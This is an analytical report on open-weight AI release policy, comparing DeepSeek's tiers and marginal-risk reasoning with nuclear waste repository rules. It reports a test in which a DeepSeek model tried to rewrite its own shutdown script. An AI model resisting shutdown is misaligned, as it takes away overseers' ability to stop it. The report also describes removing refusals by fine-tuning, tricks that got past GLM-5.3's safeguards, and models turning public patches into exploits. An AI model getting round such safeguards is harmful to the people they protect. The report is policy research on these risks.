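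DeepSeek rates a model by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading models that companies offer only as a hosted service. This rating determines what DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights.

| Tier | How the model compares | Before DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
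| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the leading hosted ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of a staged release, committee approval |
| L3 | Level with the leading hosted models or ahead of them | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, committee approval |

A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), DeepSeek has five red lines, and each depends on where the model runs, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can delay the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities.

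According to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards for L2 models that still work after release. Repository engineers similarly rely on clay and copper rather than on guards.

Repositories also have a counterpart to the safety margin at L3, but one that outsiders can check. Posiva's published base scenario puts releases at about a ten-thousandth of the Finnish limits. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek records its margin internally, relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and has not promised to publish the full analysis. 程 calls measuring this margin one of the policy's real tests.

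The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams. It can invite outside experts, and the staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. But DeepSeek makes the final decision itself, whereas Posiva needed a licence from the Finnish government.

The policy's status is uncertain. On 4 December 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website.

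### Testing without the hosted safeguards

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas with its hosted safeguards switched off. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of tests with DeepSeek's filters on and in 40 percent with them off. Testing only the hosted version would therefore have understated the unfiltered rate by more than a factor of three.

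Switching off the filters leaves in place the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model, which a hostile user can remove. Neither 赵 nor 程 mentions DeepSeek fine-tuning the model to do harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Without that step, the test measures what a casual user would get from the weights and probably understates what a determined user could get.

DeepSeek also assesses whether a model is inclined to use a dangerous ability. It distinguishes between models that can deceive but tend not to and models that do deceive, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but much less reassuring for published weights, because fine-tuning can cheaply change a model's inclinations.

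### Marginal risk and the case for using it

DeepSeek's tiers are a rough way of estimating marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already there:

marginal risk = total risk with the release − total risk without it

Total risk is the risk from all available models and tools together, which an analyst might express as the chance per year of a catastrophe above a certain size. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, so developers compare test scores instead. With its L1 tier, DeepSeek in effect assumes that a model weaker than the best open-weight one adds almost nothing to total risk.

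In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. They ask analysts to name a specific threat and describe the risks and defences that would exist without open models. They also ask analysts to provide evidence of what open models add, explain how easily society could defend itself against the addition, and state the uncertainties. Many earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. A study might show that a model would explain a dangerous procedure but not check whether the same explanation could be found with a search engine.

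It makes sense to measure a new model's risk against models already available. If thousands of people have an equally capable model on their own machines, withholding another one protects hardly anybody and deprives researchers, small companies and people with confidential data of something useful.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) went further, arguing that governments should allow open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of unacceptable risk. It found little evidence that open models were materially raising catastrophic risk above the existing baseline. It also pointed to protections outside the model, such as controls on the ingredients of weapons, and warned that keeping open models behind the frontier would leave everyone renting AI from a few large companies.

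That rule reverses the burden of proof in a safety case. The essay supports some duties for developers, including outside evaluations before release and a documented decision, and cites the nuclear industry as a field that already works this way. But its evidence is from August 2025, when it could still describe the advantage the best models gave bad actors as negligible. Eight months later, Anthropic reported that its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

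### Inkling, a release judged by what it added

Thinking Machines relied on marginal risk when it released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Neither was at the frontier, so the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Its staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it. They also tried harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations got early access to Inkling:

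- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out weapons and hacking abilities.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. The results were still comparable to those of existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

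This fine-tuning removed refusals, like the first stage of OpenAI's gpt-oss test, but left out the later training in biology and hacking. The Inkling result is therefore better evidence of the capabilities the model already had than of those further training could add.

Thinking Machines calls it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility could make an existing ability meaningfully easier to use. DeepSeek's tiers could miss this kind of risk. A model slightly weaker than the best open-weight one would fall into L1 even if it ran on an ordinary laptop and the stronger one needed a rack of expensive chips. The weaker model might then give many more people access to a dangerous ability.

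Inkling's assessment does not include an estimate of total risk. One of the company's reasons for release was that defenders already faced models at or above Inkling's level. That is a fair reason to think Inkling changed little, but it does not show that defenders were coping with those models.

### Kimi K3 and the distance to the frontier

The set of models already available can change quickly. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat every rival in blind tests of frontend coding (building the visible part of a website). Moonshot published the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). From then on, developers estimating marginal risk could count Kimi K3 among the models already available.

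Open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, according to Casper and colleagues, though Kimi K3's first place in frontend coding shows that the lag can vanish on a particular task. Two Chinese developers have given other assessments, but these are less relevant because they compare China with America, not open models with closed ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China was two years behind because it had only 5 percent of America's computing power. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, said in January that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all.

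In DeepSeek's policy, the lag between hosted and open-weight models determines how long a model stays in the strict tiers. Suppose the leading hosted models score 60 on a hacking test and gain 10 points a year, and the best open-weight models are a year behind, with a score of 50. A model that scores 60 starts in L3. It drops to L2 as soon as the hosted models improve, and to L1 after a year, when the open-weight models pass 60, even though its weights are as dangerous as they were at the start. With a lag of six months, the same model would reach L1 in six months.

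DeepSeek's red lines are a more stable standard, but it applies them only from L2 upwards. A model that would have needed a red-line analysis in January could need only the standard assessment a year later if a single competitor, even one with no safety policy, had published a stronger model in the meantime. DeepSeek could still refuse to publish its model, because it has promised not to proceed with any release whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable.

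The tiers also become ambiguous if an open-weight model overtakes the hosted ones in a risk area. If the best open-weight model scored 80 and the best hosted model 75, a new model scoring 77 would fall in L1 because it is weaker than the best open-weight model, but also in L3 because it is ahead of the best hosted one. The cautious reading is that the stricter tier should apply.

An engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang a different reason for thinking that a release changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run China's largest models at a scale that would threaten the country's security, and that the United States, which has the computing power, already has stronger models. This argument is about how much a release adds to the threat from other states, and it is weaker when applied to a criminal who needs only one rented machine.

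### How a model's marginal risk can fall to zero

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1.0 percent a year. A developer publishes model A, and the chance rises to 1.4 percent, so A's marginal risk is 0.4 percentage points. Another developer then publishes model B, which is stronger and can do everything A can, and the chance rises to 2.0 percent.

If A now disappeared, the risk would stay at 2.0 percent, because anyone who wanted to misuse A could use B instead. A's marginal risk is therefore

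2.0 − 2.0 = 0

B's marginal risk is 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 points, since without B people would still have A. The total risk has risen by 1.0 point, from 1.0 to 2.0 percent, but the two marginal risks now add up to only 0.6 points, so the other 0.4 points no longer count against either developer.

A third developer might then publish model C, with the same abilities as B. Removing any one of the three models would not change the risk, so each developer could truthfully claim that its model adds none. The yearly risk would still be twice what it was before the first release.

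Each of these figures correctly measures what would happen if one model disappeared. To measure the combined effect of open models, an analyst has to compare the present with a world in which none of them had been released.

The 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that publishing models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, compared with a world where such models exist only as well-guarded hosted services. Most of that average comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, whose death toll the essay puts at around 30 million.

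The estimate is very rough. An extra 0.1 percent chance per year of 30 million deaths averages 30,000 deaths a year. An average of 100,000 would require an extra chance of about 0.33 percent, or a deadlier disease. In the essay, the increase is "somewhat more than 0.1%", and the answer depends heavily on how many competent bioterrorists there are. But even if the figure of 100,000 were right, twenty equally capable open-weight models could each have a marginal risk close to zero when measured against the other nineteen.

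### Decay and fixed limits

Radioactive waste becomes less hazardous as it decays, regardless of what is buried elsewhere. Model A's marginal risk, however, fell to zero only because a more dangerous model, B, became available. If B became unavailable, A's marginal risk would return to 0.4 points.

Hosted models often become unavailable, which rarely happens to published weights. Suppose a developer publishes a model because a hosted service with weak filters already offers the same abilities. If the service later tightens its filters, the published model becomes the easier route to misuse, and its marginal risk goes up. An alternative should therefore count as a reason for release only if it will last as long as the weights. DeepSeek's policy handles this well, because a new model can qualify for L1 only if a stronger one is already downloadable. Hosted models affect only whether the stricter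 requirements apply.

A dose constraint also differs from a marginal test in that it does not loosen when other sources of radiation exist. A country with one leaking repository could not use that leak to justify letting a second repository leak just as much.

The dose constraint for a repository also limits only an added risk, because it applies to the dose from the repository and not to natural background radiation. But regulators set it in advance, allowing for other sources. The IAEA standard limits a member of the public to 1 millisievert a year from all planned sources combined, and to 0.3 millisieverts from a single repository. Someone who received the maximum from three repositories would get 0.9 millisieverts a year, still within the overall limit. A marginal test for AI models has no such limit on total risk.

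### Waste that exists and releases that are optional

A repository operator could make a stronger argument from marginal risk than most model developers could, because the waste already exists and the alternative to burying it is guarding it at the surface. If burial is safer than centuries of storage, the repository's marginal risk is negative. Regulators still require the operator to meet the fixed limit, and do not accept a favorable comparison with storage as a complete safety case.

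A developer can avoid any risk from publication by not publishing the weights, which seems to justify a stricter standard for models than for waste. But a published model brings benefits that a sealed repository does not, and a limit that ignored them could block releases that do far more good than harm.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* attempts to weigh the estimated deaths against the benefits of publishing the weights. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. For economic benefits alone to offset that cost, publishing the weights would have to raise output by roughly 0.1 to 1 percent more than offering the same models as a hosted service. The essay expresses doubt that it would.

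The essay still concludes that the benefits of release would probably outweigh the harm, because open weights help outside safety researchers and make the public more aware of AI. Both could reduce the risk that AI systems take control from people, which the essay puts at roughly 30 percent. A reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide much of the benefit to safety research without publishing their most capable weights. The essay does not recommend campaigning for such releases, and it says it would be "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to publish a model with a reasonable chance of being this dangerous.

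A repository regulator never has to weigh such a gamble, because the dose constraint protects each person near the site, however much electricity the reactors supplied to everyone else. The victims of a pandemic might have had no say in a model's release and no benefit from it, so comparing total benefits with total deaths leaves out the protection of individuals that radiation rules treat as essential.

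### Ten small additions

A marginal test also has trouble with a series of releases. Suppose that a rule allows any release that adds less than 0.2 percentage points to a yearly risk of 1 percent. Ten developers each publish a model that adds 0.1 points. All ten pass, and together they double the risk:

1.0 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.0 percent

In general, if the starting risk is R0 and the rule allows each release to add up to m, then n releases can raise the total to

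R0 + n × m

The rule limits m but not n, so it sets no limit on the total. Wallace and colleagues raised the same worry when they assessed gpt-oss.

Added risks do not always accumulate like this. Ten near-copies of one model together add little more risk than the first alone, as with models B and C. But developers usually publish a new model because it can do something better than the last one. Society may also adapt its defences between releases and so lower the starting risk, but the test does not check whether it has.

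Another reply is that blocking the tenth release would prevent only a tenth of the increase and would punish one developer for what nine others did. This is a good argument against expecting a single company to solve the problem, but it also suggests that somebody should set a limit for all developers.

Chinese scholars have proposed rules of that sort. Cheung and Wang describe a plan by Chen Bing of Nankai University under which developers would register basic open models with the government and submit frontier models to a security assessment. Technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing any weights that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. Huang's ban resembles a dose constraint, because it would apply even if a competitor had already published a similar model. Neither proposal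 had become law by August 2026.

DeepSeek partly addresses this problem. 程 reports that the company records each hazard's severity, likelihood, uncertainty and sources of uncertainty, along with the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. Recording the cumulative contribution improves on a purely marginal test, but its value depends on whose releases DeepSeek counts. In the example above, a company that counted only its own would see 0.1 points. DeepSeek would also need a ceiling for these records to stop a release, and it has not announced a numerical one.

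A simple fix would be to compare every new model with what was available on a fixed date instead of with the latest competitor. In the example, the first release would bring the total increase since that date to 0.1 points. The second would bring it to 0.2 and fail, because the rule requires less than 0.2. Finland's rule for isotopes is similar because each isotope uses up part of a shared allowance.

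Using a fixed date has drawbacks. If one developer ignored the rule and published a much stronger model, the fixed date would block later releases that added no risk. Early developers would also use up the allowance, leaving none for later ones. A regulator could leave some room for harmless releases, but it should not move the date forward whenever a stronger model appeared, because that would bring back the original problem. A better reason to allow more releases would be evidence that defences had improved enough to lower the total risk.

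## The software flaws of autumn 2026: surroundings that change and defend themselves

A model's tier in DeepSeek's policy depends on what other companies have published. The model's surroundings also change because people keep repairing the software it could attack and building new tools for attacking that software. Repository engineers have to account for change over far longer periods, and they model changes in nature but leave out changes in people.

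### Holding society constant

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001) requires the DOE to account for changes in geology, groundwater and climate over a million years, using cautious but reasonable assumptions. The DOE must also assume that society, human biology, knowledge and technology will remain as they are at the time of its licence application. The rules for WIPP contain a similar instruction.

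The DOE therefore calculates the dose to a person who eats and lives like an average present-day resident of Amargosa Valley, a desert town near the site. It bases these habits on surveys of the residents. It also assumes that this person lives above the most contaminated groundwater and drinks two litres of it a day.

Specialists call such a set of assumed surroundings a reference biosphere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in *Required characteristics of the reference biosphere*, requires the reference biosphere for Yucca Mountain to fit present knowledge of the region. An IAEA project called BIOMASS developed a general method in which the assessor chooses a climate and a landscape, lists the routes by which radioactive atoms could reach people there, and calculates the dose to a hypothetical group with stated habits. Finland's self-sufficient family, with its small lake and shallow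 well, is one such group.

Regulators hold society constant because nobody can predict how it will change. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001) drew on a 1995 National Research Council study, which concluded that scientists cannot forecast how people near the site will live, so regulators have to choose an assumption. Geologists can use a fault's past movements to put limits on how far it will move, but no similar record exists for predicting people's habits.

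This is tolerable because a radiation dose depends only partly on how people live. For drinking water, the yearly dose D is

D = C × V × k

where C is the radioactivity in each litre, V is the number of litres a person drinks in a year, and k is the dose from each unit of radioactivity swallowed. The barriers and the geology determine C, and human biology determines k. Only V is a matter of habit. Two litres a day comes to 730 litres a year, and someone who drank twice as much would receive twice the dose, but nobody could drink fifty times as much. Diet leaves more room for error. Even so, a repository whose calculated doses were a hundredth of the limit could absorb a tenfold mistake.

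Some of the errors are also on the safe side, since future residents may filter their water or cure the cancers that radiation causes.

The convention works less well where technology affects the hazard. For example, the drilling rate that the DOE has to assume at WIPP tripled in 27 years. For a published model, technology affects almost everything, including which systems someone can use it to break into and how soon anyone repairs them. A developer who assumed in the spring of 2026 that none of this would change would have been wrong by the autumn.

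### From April to November

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break into a program or the computer running it. An exploit is code that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change that fixes the flaw.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model, could find and exploit vulnerabilities with little human help. It did not put the model on general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, access to the model to search their own and open-source software for flaws. Within a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them not yet public. About 150 more organisations joined in June.

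Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used public records to see what followed. By June the Glasswing firms were disclosing more than four times as many flaws a month as in 2025. Mosk mainly compares them with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. Relative to those firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms.

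The share of flaws that attackers exploit can fall while the number stays the same. If attackers exploit 14 flaws out of 1,000 one year and 14 out of 2,800 the next, the share falls from 1.4 to 0.5 percent. Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with large firms outside China and found no change in the number of exploited flaws. The defenders seem to have fixed many flaws that attackers had not found.

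In late August the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could also build complete exploits by itself. A run of critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, including the code-sharing service GitLab, and people online named it "Black October". Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that programmers patched more than a thousand flaws that month in just the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

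Attacks were slower to show up in official reports. As of 3 November, experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise to software that lets AI models carry out attacks largely by themselves. Security teams originally used such tools to test their own defences. The most prominent tool, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

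The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses behind these attacks were new. Attackers were taking minutes to find forgotten access keys and unprotected interfaces that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Much of the autumn's damage therefore came from old, careless mistakes that had become easy to exploit, rather than from the newly discovered flaws.

### The part played by open weights

The surge in discovered flaws began with a closed model, months before anyone could download a comparable one. The attacks are harder to attribute to a particular kind of model. The NCSC blamed falling costs on attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers give criminals access to hosted models, and the agency did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resellers.

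The timing points towards GLM-5.3, whose weights came out just before the rise began. Z.ai had delayed them by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But the attack software was spreading at the same time, and an older model could probably have found many of the forgotten keys. Over the summer, closed models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly through basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords.

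*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests and never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer. The exact rate matters little for published weights, because a determined user can fine-tune the refusals away.

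Defenders also use open weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as open weights in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and had seen mainly the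 first.

That distinction is fair, and predictions of general chaos had not come true by then. But GLM-5.3's record is a poor test of what an April leak would have done. By late August, Glasswing partners had spent nearly five months repairing their software using a model of similar ability. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before most of those repairs.

### Giving defenders a head start

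In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. The first model with a dangerous ability is expensive to build, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, so keeping that ability from criminals forever would take more and more surveillance. She proposes using the buffer to strengthen defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm from abilities that would spread anyway.

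*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains that defenders need the time because a repair takes more steps than an attack. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. A better model speeds up the technical work on both sides but does not make people install updates sooner.

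Suppose that finding a flaw, writing an exploit, writing a patch and testing it each take two weeks, shipping takes one week and installation takes ten. The attacker is ready after 4 weeks, and the last user is safe after 17. If a new model halves each of the two-week steps for both sides, the attacker is ready after 2 weeks and the last user is safe after 14, so the time during which some users are exposed shrinks only from 13 weeks to 12.

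A head start does more. If D is the time from the start of a defender's search for a flaw to the last installation, A is the time an attacker needs to find the flaw and build an exploit, and H is how much earlier the defender starts searching, then users are exposed for

D − H − A

or not at all if the result is negative. With the faster model, D is 14 weeks and A is 2, so a head start of 8 weeks cuts the exposure from 12 weeks to 4. Landolt and colleagues reach the same general conclusion with a game between an attacker and a defender. Giving both sides a better model at once does not help the defender, whereas giving it to the defender first does. They took their estimates of AI ability from a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

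GLM-5.3's weights arrived about 20 weeks after Glasswing's launch. Defenders could not search all their software on the first day, so they had less time to fix some flaws. Software companies usually get 90 days to fix a reported flaw before it becomes public, so a company that learned of one in June could still have been within its deadline when the weights came out. Organisations outside the programme had no head start of their own, though they benefited when partners fixed software they used. Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, also turned to less protected companies. Mosk found that those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many elsewhere.

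The interval may also be shrinking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

### When the repair gives the flaw away

Firefox had one of the best head starts. Its maker, Mozilla, used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the model's public release. Yet in experiments by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 broke into all six versions of the browser released between 17 September and 26 October.

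*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used public repairs to Firefox to build attacks that could read files on a visitor's computer. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so its repairs are public before users receive them, and a repair shows where the flaw was. Each successful attack cost about 1,000 dollars in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. None of the companies providing access to the model stopped the experiments, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

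The result has limits. The team spent over $100,000 on preparation and testing, and similar attacks on Google's Chrome cost about as much and failed. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the team reported and Mozilla fixed in the next release.

Still, a head start in finding old flaws does little against this method, because every new repair gives attackers a new clue. Both browsers now update weekly. Even if each repair went into the next update, a repair published just after an update would wait seven days, and an attacker who needed two days to exploit the flaw would have five left. Many other programs update far less often. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that a patch protects only once people have adopted it, so the months between a closed model and its open equivalent are not all months of useful defence.

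Defenders are also less free to use AI than attackers. A company that lets a model change its live systems can shut itself down by mistake, whereas an attacker hardly cares if a target crashes. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more for now, partly because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

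### Biological defences are slower

A vendor can copy a patch to a million machines in a day, but a vaccine has to go through trials, then be manufactured and given to people one at a time. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised its first vaccine that December. Those 11 months were exceptionally fast for a vaccine, but still longer than the lag between closed and open models in hacking. If the lag in biology is similar, a vaccine begun when a closed model shows a dangerous ability may not be ready when open models catch up.

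Toner suggests measures that would help against many diseases, such as stockpiling protective equipment, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and monitoring for outbreaks. She also mentions DNA screening, where companies that make DNA check what customers order. She is not a biosecurity expert and offers the list only as a sketch. Most of these measures need years of funding, and screening works poorly if customers can go to a company that doesn't do it. Defences that depend on policy can also disappear. The screening rules Toner gives as an example come from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

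*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, August 2026) describes a test in which an open-weight model without safeguards answered a question about making poliovirus. This does not show that the instructions would work, but if they did, the danger would depend heavily on how many people had been vaccinated against polio, which health agencies already track. Vaccination rates change slowly, which helps a safety case because a high rate this year will probably still be high next year.

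Mistakes about future defences are also harder to reverse in biology, because an epidemic can kill people, whereas a company can often restore its files from a backup after a cyberattack. A developer could reasonably give some credit to expected improvements in software security, but for biology it would be safer to count only defences that already exist.

### An expiry date for the argument

When surroundings change within months, a safety case should state how long its assumptions are likely to hold. If a case relies on n assumptions, and assumption i is good for a time T_i, the whole case is good for

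T = min(T_1, T_2, …, T_n)

If a developer expects browser makers to keep releasing weekly updates for two years, vaccination rates to hold for five, and attackers to lack a certain automated tool for six months, a safety case that depends on all three expectations expires after six months.

WIPP offers a partial precedent for expiry dates, since the DOE has to renew its application every five years. But WIPP is still open, so its operator can change the design or stop deliveries if problems emerge. When the safety case for a released model expires, the weights remain in circulation. An expiry date is most useful before release, when it stops a developer from relying on an old assessment. A safety case completed in July 2026 would not have covered GLM-5.3, the autumn's attacks or the Firefox results.

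The developer needs a separate argument for the years after the expiry date. The developer could show that the model would remain acceptable even if the listed defences failed, or that specific repairs will make the model's dangerous abilities useless by then. Without one of these arguments, the assessment covers only a few months, although the file may last for decades.

The case should also name each defence precisely enough for someone to check it. "Society will adapt" is too vague. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring a society's resilience to AI risks, and a developer could do the same for the particular defences it relies on. The measures below are examples.

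| Defence | What to measure | Who could watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Software patches | Days from a public repair to installation on 95 percent of machines | Software vendors |
| Basic security | Share of organisations with exposed keys or unprotected interfaces | National cyber agencies |
| DNA-order screening | Share of orders that companies screen | Health or trade regulators |
| Vaccination | Share of people protected, and doses in stock | Health agencies |

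Some institutions already do part of this work. The NCSC publishes warnings, and in July 2026 the White House announced a clearinghouse to check software flaws found with AI assistance and report them to the people who can fix them. Neither has taken responsibility for telling a developer that an assumption in its safety case has failed. According to MacCarthy, the US government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open-weight models.

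Watchers also need time to notice a change. The rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September, but the NCSC did not report it until late November. If a safety case lasted six months, more than a third of that time would have passed before the report, so the expiry date has to allow for the delay.

Any reliance on watchers conflicts with the rule that deep repositories may not depend on upkeep after closure. Patching software and screening DNA orders are both forms of upkeep. A developer could still count a defence in its risk calculation for a limited time if a named body had agreed to maintain it and had the money to do so. After that, or if no such body exists, the developer should calculate the risk without the defence, just as the DOE must ignore guards and fences at WIPP after the first hundred years.

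## The Asse II mine and withdrawn models: taking back what was released

When the safety case for a published model expires, its developer may want the model back. A repository operator may also want to retrieve its waste if a barrier fails or someone finds a better way to treat it. The operator of the Asse II mine in Germany is now trying to remove all the waste stored there. Its experience shows what retrieval involves even when everyone knows where the waste is.

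### Germany's leaking salt mine

The German government bought Asse II, a disused salt mine in Lower Saxony, in 1965 for research into waste disposal. Between 1967 and 1978 a state research institute put about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste there. In the later years workers tipped most of the drums down a slope of salt and covered them with more salt, which was quick and reduced the workers' radiation doses. Nobody planned to take the drums out again. BGE, the federal company that now runs the mine, calls it "not a safe place" for them.

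Groundwater from the overlying rock enters the mine through salt loosened by decades of digging, and the mine is becoming less stable. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Frage zur Rückholung der radioaktiven Abfälle aus der Schachtanlage Asse II* (2020) describes the legal response. Parliament ordered the mine's closure in 2009 and added in 2013 that the operator should retrieve the waste first. The operator must stop if retrieval would endanger residents or workers unacceptably, for instance by exceeding the dose limits.

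Asse II is weak evidence of how likely a modern repository is to fail, because its waste went in two decades before the modern safety case existed and nuclear law has applied to the mine only since 2009. The mine is still unsealed, so retrieving its waste should be easier than retrieving waste from a closed repository.

### What retrieval takes

Retrieving the waste from Asse II is still very hard. BGE's *Projektleistungsbericht 2017* (2026) describes 47,000 cubic metres of waste in 13 chambers, 511 to 750 metres down, and says that nobody in the world has done a comparable retrieval. The old tunnels beside the chambers are too damaged to use, so BGE has to sink a new shaft, dig a second mine next to the first, develop remote-controlled machines to lift the drums, and build a treatment plant and a store at the surface.

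BGE's 2020 plan was to start retrieval in 2033, but its *Construction of Asse 5 shaft pushes back retrieval* (2026) abandons that date without setting a new one. BGE now expects to start clearing the site for the shaft in 2031 and to have the hoist ready in 2039. It can start digging the second mine only after that. BGE applied for the first licence in June 2025, but Niedersächsisches Umweltministerium complains in its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025 Gesamtkoordinator der Landesregierung für die Schachtanlage Asse II* that the application lacks documents needed to examine it. BGE (2025) had acknowledged that it would supply these over the following years.

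The project cost 739 million euros from 2022 to 2025, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Fortgang, Kostenentwicklung und Verwaltungssteuerung bei der Rückholung der radioaktiven Abfälle* (2026). BGE has estimated the cost of preparing for retrieval, including upkeep of the mine, at about 4.7 billion euros, give or take 30 percent. The government says nobody can yet estimate the total cost.

Meanwhile, BGE has to keep the mine open and catch the brine. The main collection point dried up in October 2024 because the brine had started flowing down another route, and BGE could not collect it there again until March 2026. If the inflow becomes uncontrollable, BGE plans to flood the mine with a magnesium chloride solution that would slow the escape of radioactive material. It wants to stockpile 1.2 million cubic metres of the solution, which would cost about 494 million euros, including 30 years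 of storage.

BGE has calculated what would happen if it had to leave all the waste behind. With every emergency measure in place, the dose to people nearby would peak at 0.02 millisieverts a year after about 2,500 years. With the measures only partly finished, it would peak at 0.45 millisieverts a year after about 800 years, which is above the IAEA's ceiling of 0.3 for a new repository. These results are preliminary and rest on some deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Given the lower figure, it is fair to question whether retrieval is worth billions of euros and some radiation exposure for the workers, but the government still considers retrieval the safest option.

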